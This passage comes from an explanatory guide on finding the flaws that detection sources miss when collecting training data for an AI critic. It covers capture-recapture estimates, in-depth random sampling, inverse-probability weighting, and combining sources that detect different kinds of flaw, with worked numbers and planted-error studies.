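
Suppose inspectors must find at least 57% of the defects before they stop, and they have found 20 of 30. An estimate that is 20% too low puts the total at 24, so they appear to have found 83% instead of 67%, and stopping is the right decision either way. But if they had found only 15 defects, the same error would make 50% look like 63%, and they would stop too early. Since estimates tend to be too low, a developer should treat a large estimate of missing flaws as a reason to keep looking, but not treat a small one as proof that few remain.

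The method also requires someone to decide when two reports describe the same flaw. In the NASA inspections, two people had to combine the lists because a defect could appear in several places and inspectors could describe it differently. Missed matches would have made the overlap too small and the estimate too high. A developer should therefore record which source found each flaw. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) notes that without information on shared findings, an estimate requires data from several inspected items.

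*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most studies had evaluated the method and that practical experience with it was still needed.

### Reviewing a small random sample in depth

People can find what a source misses more directly by examining a small random sample, like the one suggested earlier for expert review, much more thoroughly than usual. The sample has to include outputs in which the source found no flaws. Reviewers can then see which kinds of flaw exist and how often the source detects each.

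If a kind of flaw affects a share p of outputs and the reviewers recognise it with probability r, the chance that a sample of n outputs reveals no example is:

chance of missing it entirely = (1 − p × r)ⁿ

Suppose 1% of outputs contain a certain flaw. Reviewers who always recognise it have a 5% chance of finding no example in a sample of 300. That chance rises to 22% if they recognise it half the time, and to 100%, however large the sample, if they never recognise it.

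A developer looking for unsafe code needs at least one reviewer who knows about security and has time to run the program on hostile inputs. Three hundred reviews at $20 each would cost $6,000, and reviews this thorough would probably cost much more. If the budget is limited, reviewing fewer outputs thoroughly is better than reviewing many less thoroughly, because a larger sample doesn't help reviewers find flaws they can't recognise.

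Reviewers should also check flaws flagged in outputs that the developer believes are sound. In another of Dong's studies, an AI auditor flagged 12 of 74 scientific reports that he had built to be free of errors. A check of each flag found that eight were right, and these would otherwise have counted as false alarms. Several of those eight reports said that a program had run on the inputs in a certain file, when the inputs were written into the program's test.

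### What weighting can and cannot correct

Once a random sample has shown how often a source detects each kind of flaw, the developer can give the rarely detected kinds more weight in training:

weight = 1 / chance of detection

In the first example, each crash gets a weight of 1.05 and each wrong output a weight of 1.67. The 19 crashes then count as 20 and the 30 wrong outputs as 50, which restores the real ratio between them.

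Giving detected flaws more weight assumes that they resemble the undetected flaws of the same kind. If the tests catch wrong outputs only on ordinary inputs, giving those examples more weight won't teach the critic about errors on unusual inputs. The developer could treat errors on ordinary and unusual inputs as separate kinds, but would then need to know the chance of detecting each.

Large weights are also unreliable. Suppose the random sample contains 20 flaws of one kind and the source detected one of them. The estimated chance of detection is 5%, which gives a weight of 20. But with so few examples, the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%, so the correct weight could be as low as 4 or as high as several hundred. Any wrong label in that group would also count 20 times. A developer can limit the damage by capping the weights, but this leaves some of the bias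 in place.

Reweighting can't recover the unsafe code, because the collection has no examples of it. The developer also can't tell from the collection alone that unsafe code is missing. If another generator never wrote unsafe code but made crashes and wrong outputs in the same ratio of two to five, the same tests would produce the same mix of 39% crashes and 61% wrong outputs.

### Adding a source that detects something else

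Finding the missing kind of flaw requires a source with some chance of detecting it. Suppose the developer adds security reviewers who find 40% of the unsafe code and nothing else. For every 100 flaws, the collection now contains 19 crashes, 30 wrong outputs and 12 cases of unsafe code, which are 31%, 49% and 20% of the collection. This is much closer to the real mix, and weighting can now correct the rest by counting each unsafe example as 2.5.

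If two sources detect a kind of flaw with probabilities d₁ and d₂, and their successes are independent, together they detect it with probability:

combined chance of detection = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)

Two sources that each detect 60% of wrong outputs would together detect 84% if they missed errors independently. But if neither source can detect unsafe code, combining them won't help. A developer should therefore choose an additional source that detects flaws the existing ones miss, even if it finds fewer flaws overall.

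Dong planted errors in copies of his 74 scientific reports. In 49 copies, the report disagreed with its results file or with the log of the program's run, and an automatic check of the numbers caught every one. In the other 25, he wrote the same wrong value in all three places. The automatic check caught none of these because the values matched, but the AI auditor caught 23, usually by working out the result from the code. Two of those 23 findings rested on mistaken calculations, so the auditor's explanations needed checking before anyone could use them as reference flaws.

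Combining sources worked less well in the data study, where the rule-based program and the auditor both missed every shuffled target column. Each shuffled value looked normal by itself, and the error was visible only when the value was compared with the rest of its row. Detecting these errors would probably take a third kind of check, such as a statistical model that predicts the target from the other columns and reports rows that don't fit.
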